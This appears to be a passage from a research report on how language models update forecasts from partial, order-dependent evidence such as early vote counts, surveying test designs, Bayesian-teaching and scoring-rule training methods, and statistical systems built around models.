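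In the first race, candidate A does 4 points better than expected, taking 60 percent of the in-person vote and 48 percent of the mail vote, and wins with 54 percent. In the second, A does 4 points worse than expected, taking 52 percent in person and 40 percent by mail, and loses with 46 percent. If officials count in-person ballots first, A leads early in both races but keeps the lead only in the first. If they count the ballots in random order, A has about 54 percent halfway through the count in the first race and about 46 percent in the second.

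Consider four readers who estimate A's final share when half the ballots are in. One is correct. The second neglects selection and takes every count as typical. The third allows for the order but doubles every surprise, and the fourth distrusts all early results and keeps to the forecast:

| Reader | Random order, A wins | Random order, A loses | In-person first, A wins | In-person first, A loses |
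|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Selection neglect | 54 | 46 | 60 | 52 |
| General overreaction | 58 | 42 | 58 | 42 |
| Blanket distrust | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Selection neglect produces an error only when in-person ballots come first, and the error is 6 points in A's favor whether A wins or loses. General overreaction produces 4-point errors in the direction of the surprise, whichever ballots come first. Blanket distrust produces errors of the same size in the opposite direction.

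The random order is necessary because models may react too strongly to whatever comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same item at four positions among ten and found that in four model configurations, the item moved the stated probability further when it came first. This effect should appear in both orders, so subtracting the random-order error from the in-person-first error removes most of it. Candidate B should lead early in half of the races, in case a model favors one candidate's name.

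The test needs early leads to last as often as they vanish. If every early lead vanished, a model could get a perfect score by always betting against the leader, without looking at the ballots. Traders who expected Ken Paxton to overtake John Cornyn in Texas would have done well on a test like that.

Each race should run once with the counting order stated and once with only the type of each batch and the past results. A model that is correct only when the order is stated can do the calculation but does not notice when it needs to, as in Min and colleagues' test of implicitly partial records. A model that is wrong in both versions probably can't do the calculation. The prompt should also state when the order is random, because otherwise a model that stops updating at any mention of the counting order would seem to have understood the warning.

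A model has a separate problem if its answers still depend on the order in which the evidence arrived once it has all of it. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found this in a language model that received the same observations in different orders, while a standard statistical model reached the same result every time.

A test for early commitment should also let the model call the race or wait, and should state the penalty for a wrong call and for waiting. The mail vote would have to be less predictable, so that at half-time the correct probability of a win might be 0.75. If a wrong call loses 5 points and waiting loses 1, a model that gives a probability of 0.75 should wait, and calling the race would be early commitment. A model that gives 0.95 and calls the race has acted consistently with that probability, but it has misread the count. Asking for the probability in a separate copy of the conversation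 would keep the question from influencing the decision.

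## Training models and building systems that update at the right pace

Someone whose model updates badly can retrain it or build a system around it that does part of the updating. Both approaches have worked in published tests. The training methods differ mainly in what they reward, and every reward tried so far fails to penalize some errors.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the guesses of a program that follows Bayes' rule. The task is to book flights for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user wanted. The user never states preferences, so the model has to infer them from the user's choices.

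The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, first treats all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then revises their probabilities after each choice. It picks the user's flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first round, and instructions to reason step by step did not help much.

The researchers created two sets of training conversations. In one, an "oracle" assistant that knew the user's preferences always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made its best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. They then trained three small models to reproduce one assistant's recommendations or the other's. The table shows how often each model picked the user's choice, in percent. The figures for hotels and shopping are from the final round:

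| Model | Training | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | none | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | none | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | none | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
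| | oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The models trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping came from transfer. It would be hard to write a Bayesian program for the shopping task because it uses real product descriptions.

The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it is often wrong and the oracle is always right. A likely reason is that the oracle's early recommendations depend on preferences the model cannot infer. With unlimited examples this would average out, but in a limited set it is noise. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on evidence that is also available to the model.

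Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 human users, whose choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. With these users, the models with Bayesian training did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, which assumes users always choose consistently.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined how the training had changed Gemma internally. They could decode the user's probable preferences from the network's middle layers, more accurately after Bayesian training than after oracle training. The Bayesian-trained model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time, and when it disagreed, it usually favored the Assistant's second choice. The oracle-trained model agreed 69 percent of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not reliably change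 either model's agreement with the Assistant, which is correct for this task because the order of a user's choices carries no information.

### When to keep a belief and when to revise it

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one task, sets of three numbers either fit or break a hidden rule, such as "the numbers are in ascending order". Each turn, the model is given three numbers and told whether they fit, and it has to list every rule that is still possible. In the other task, it lists the possible faults in an electrical circuit as instrument readings come in.

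A program works out the correct list at each turn, and the reward measures how much the two lists overlap:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of items on both lists}}{\text{number of items on either list}}$$

If rules A and B are still possible and the model lists A, B and C, the reward is 2/3.

The researchers counted three kinds of failure: getting the list wrong after redundant evidence, getting it wrong after a correction to earlier evidence, and being thrown off by irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, in percent. They are high partly because a case counts as a failure if any of several attempts fails:

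| Training or prompt | Rules: redundant | Rules: correction | Rules: irrelevant | Circuits: redundant | Circuits: correction | Circuits: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
| Instructions on tracking evidence | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 64 | 81 |
| Trained on rules | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| Trained on circuits | 31 | 34 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

Instructions barely helped, but training on either task also improved performance on the other. The models got better at ignoring irrelevant remarks even though the training examples contained none.

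In both tasks, however, each piece of evidence either rules out a candidate or leaves it possible. The tasks contain no weak evidence, such as a voter survey or a county's first results, which rarely rule anything out. A model can therefore learn from these tasks when to revise a belief, but not how far to revise it.

### Beliefs that drift without new evidence

*From Drift to Coherence* deals with a simpler case, in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, reading its own earlier answers each time. No new evidence arrives, so the average probability of each option should stay the same. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, these averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

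The proposed training takes the model's average prediction a few answers ahead, holds it fixed as a target, and adjusts the earlier prediction to match. The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It greatly reduced drift in two small models, Llama and OLMo 3, on three sets of questions, although the training questions came from only one of those sets.

Less drift did not always mean better probabilities. The researchers also put sample answers that the model had given separately into the prompt. With five of these, the trained Llama was better calibrated on all three sets than the original model answering once, but with only one, it was worse calibrated on two of them. The researchers warn that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but not sufficient.

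A model can meet this target, as it can minimize any martingale penalty, by never changing its probabilities. One remedy is to tie the final prediction to something outside the model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this for reward models, which score other models' answers, by adding a training term that penalizes the squared difference between the score after each part of an answer and the score of the whole answer. The partial score that minimizes this term is the average final score of answers that begin the same way, as the martingale property requires. The final score still has to match people's preferences between answers, so giving every answer the same score would fail.

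### What a proper scoring rule rewards

For forecasts, it is natural to tie beliefs to the outcome. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best score on average, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The Brier score has this property. If an event has probability $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$, the average score is

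$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when $p = q$. After one red chip, the correct probability of bag A is 0.70. The table compares the Brier score with a rule that uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Lower is better for both:

| Reported probability | Average Brier score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
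| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.233 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0.70 gets the best Brier score, but a forecast of 1.00 gets the best score under the distance rule, so training on the distance rule would teach a model to overreact as much as possible.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, comparing five proper scoring rules as the reward. On 965 new questions, training on the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Answering every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.204. Training on the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, worked equally well. The least effective rule, which concentrates on forecasts near 50 percent, lowered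 the Brier score only to 0.173. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be chance.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions about events that have yet to happen. Once the outcomes are known, it scores the model's predictions with the Brier score and updates the model. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

A proper rule can stop being proper inside the training procedure. A common form of reinforcement learning samples a group of forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that the division changes which forecast the training favors. With large groups, the training aims for

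$$\text{target} \propto \frac{\text{true probability of the outcome}}{\text{spread of the rewards if that outcome occurs}}$$

If an event has a probability of 0.80 and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around that value, the Brier scores in the group vary about four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the spread therefore gives each failure only a quarter of its proper influence relative to a success. Failure is weighted at 0.05 instead of 0.20, against 0.80 for success, so the target becomes a probability of 0.94, and it keeps rising as the forecasts do. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the division made forecasts too extreme, though the outcomes the model favored were right about as often. They leave the division out, as do Turtel and colleagues.

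### Scoring forecasts along the way

Training on a score for the final answer alone does nothing about overreaction along the way. Ye and colleagues therefore scored forecasts at several dates. They used *Forecast-Dojo*, which lets a model search only the news published by a given date. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 1,028 events with about four forecast dates each, and every forecast received a Brier score against the eventual outcome. For comparison, they trained another copy on one date per event. The scores below add up the squared errors for all the options in a question, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions:

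| Training | *Forecast-Dojo* | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with notes carried forward | 0.630 | 0.545 |

On *Forecast-Dojo*, the model trained on several dates matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624. Its advantage over a model trained on one date was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end and 0.017 in the last three days, so the method helped most when most of the evidence was still missing. Some of the gain may come from training on almost four times as many different cases, though the number of training updates was the same.

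Most of the improvement came from judging the evidence better rather than finding better evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Replacing the articles the original had found with those the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them.

If each forecast is right given the evidence so far, the changes between forecasts are right too. In principle, then, using a proper score at each date makes a separate martingale penalty unnecessary. In practice, the score penalizes erratic changes only weakly. A random error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, but it makes the forecast jump noticeably from one date to the next. The best version of the model also kept no memory between forecasts. Carrying notes forward did not help, perhaps because the reward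 at each date doesn't count how much the notes improve later forecasts.

Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalize what happened instead of weighing what was known at the time. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* avoids this by never using the outcome in training. It divides a model's research into segments and rewards the reasoning in them directly. The quality of this reward depends on the standard used to judge the reasoning, and a standard that treated early results as typical would train the model to show selection neglect.

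In invented problems, the reward can use the correct probability itself. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* trained models this way and found that their beliefs improved but their decisions did not necessarily improve. A model that learns to state better probabilities could therefore still commit too early. Rewarding only decisions improved decisions but not beliefs. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing.

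### Training on unrepresentative fragments

No published study appears to have tested any of these training methods on fragments whose order carries information. Training only on randomly ordered evidence does not push a model to learn about reporting rules, because the model can ignore them without performing worse in training.

The example of three chips shown reds first makes it possible to calculate what training would need. When the first chip is red, the correct probability of bag A is about 0.60, and a reader who takes it for a random draw says 0.70. What a proper score rewards depends on the mix of training cases:

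| Training cases | Best answer after a red first chip |
|---|---|
| All random draws | 0.70 |
| All reds first | 0.60 |
| Half of each, with no sign of which | 0.64 |
| Half of each, with a sign of which | 0.70 or 0.60, depending on the rule |

In the first three rows, a model gets the best possible score by memorizing one number. It has to attend to the reporting rule only if the rule varies between cases and the prompt contains a clue to it. Min and colleagues found that small models did far worse when a record's completeness was implied than when it was stated, so some training cases should imply the rule instead of stating it.

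Real events might supply such cases, but a model would learn the lesson slowly from outcomes. Answering 0.70 when the correct probability is 0.60 worsens the average Brier score by only 0.01. In any single case, 0.70 scores 0.07 better than 0.60 if the bag is A and 0.13 worse if it is B. The average difference would take roughly 400 cases to reach twice its standard error. Training the model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner that knows the rule avoids this problem because the target is always 0.60.

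Qiu and colleagues' method would need only a new teacher and new conversations, which a computer can generate in any number. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over from chips to vote counts. Training on flight choices carried over to shopping, but Aggarwal's training against unwarranted forecasts stopped working when the answer format left no room for reasoning.

### Building a system around the model

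Of the remedies here, only an explicit statistical model has a track record with evidence whose order of arrival is informative. Election desks have used such models for decades, and the one in Texas correctly projected both Senate primaries described earlier. A language model can write the code and look up past results, while the program does the updating. Filbry and colleagues' protein problems show how much running code can help with the calculation. But someone still has to specify how the early ballots differ from the rest, and people who interpret news stories seldom have past data as detailed as county results.

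*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries to get the missing likelihoods from a language model. In separate requests, the model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would look if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The method converts the ratings into a change in log-odds and adds it to the running total. Each request includes the earlier evidence, because rating each item on its own would count overlapping reports more than once. If the order in which evidence arrives is also informative, the model would also have to rate how typical it is for this evidence to arrive at this stage.

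The main version of that system, BLF, instead has the language model rewrite a summary of its beliefs after each search. When Ye and colleagues used BLF with GLM-4.5-Air, the score on *Forecast-Dojo* improved from 0.731 to 0.671, almost as much as it did from training on one date per event. On the FutureX questions, the score improved only from 0.612 to 0.592, far less than it did from training.

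Even a trained model can benefit from leaving part of the task to a separate program. When Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate a user's preferences and had a program pick the flight from those ratings, the recommendations were generally better than the models' own.

A running tally helps a model give old evidence the right weight, as Li and colleagues' tests with coin tosses showed. A tally of election returns needs separate entries for in-person and mail ballots.

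A list of what is outstanding could supply the rest, but its wording matters. With Kobayashi and colleagues' hospital records, explaining what a gap meant helped more than just marking it. A useful entry for the count in the earlier example would therefore read "mail ballots, 40 percent of the vote, forecast 38 percent for A." A model with that entry can project the final result by simple arithmetic, as long as it also adjusts the forecast for any surprise in the votes already counted. Nobody appears to have tested such a list on partial election results. A filter such as EVLU, which accepts a revision only if it agrees with the recent trend, could make the projection worse, because the trend in Mexico's 2006 count pointed to the wrong winner for hours.

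Averaging several runs reduces random changes in a model's beliefs. Alur and colleagues have several agents research the same question independently. When they asked a language model to merge the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average. The model was more useful as a supervisor that looked up the facts the agents disagreed on. In the earlier example of a steady belief measured with an error of 10 points, averaging ten independent runs would cut the false movement over ten steps from 0.20 to 0.02. Averaging would not reduce an error that all ten runs share, such as selection neglect.

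Alur and colleagues' last step is Platt scaling, which corrects for models' tendency to hedge:

$$\text{final log-odds} = a \times \text{stated log-odds} + b$$

Past forecasts and outcomes determine $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is zero, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.80 becomes 0.94. It is unclear whether this works better than training on a proper score. According to the survey, the two methods should be compared using the same model, data and computing power.

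Neither setting can repair selection neglect if the correction uses only the stated probability. A model that gives 0.70 whenever the first chip is red needs correcting only when the rule is to report reds first, but the correction changes 0.70 to the same number under any rule. Fitting separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each reporting order would solve this, but it requires knowing the order and having enough past cases of each.
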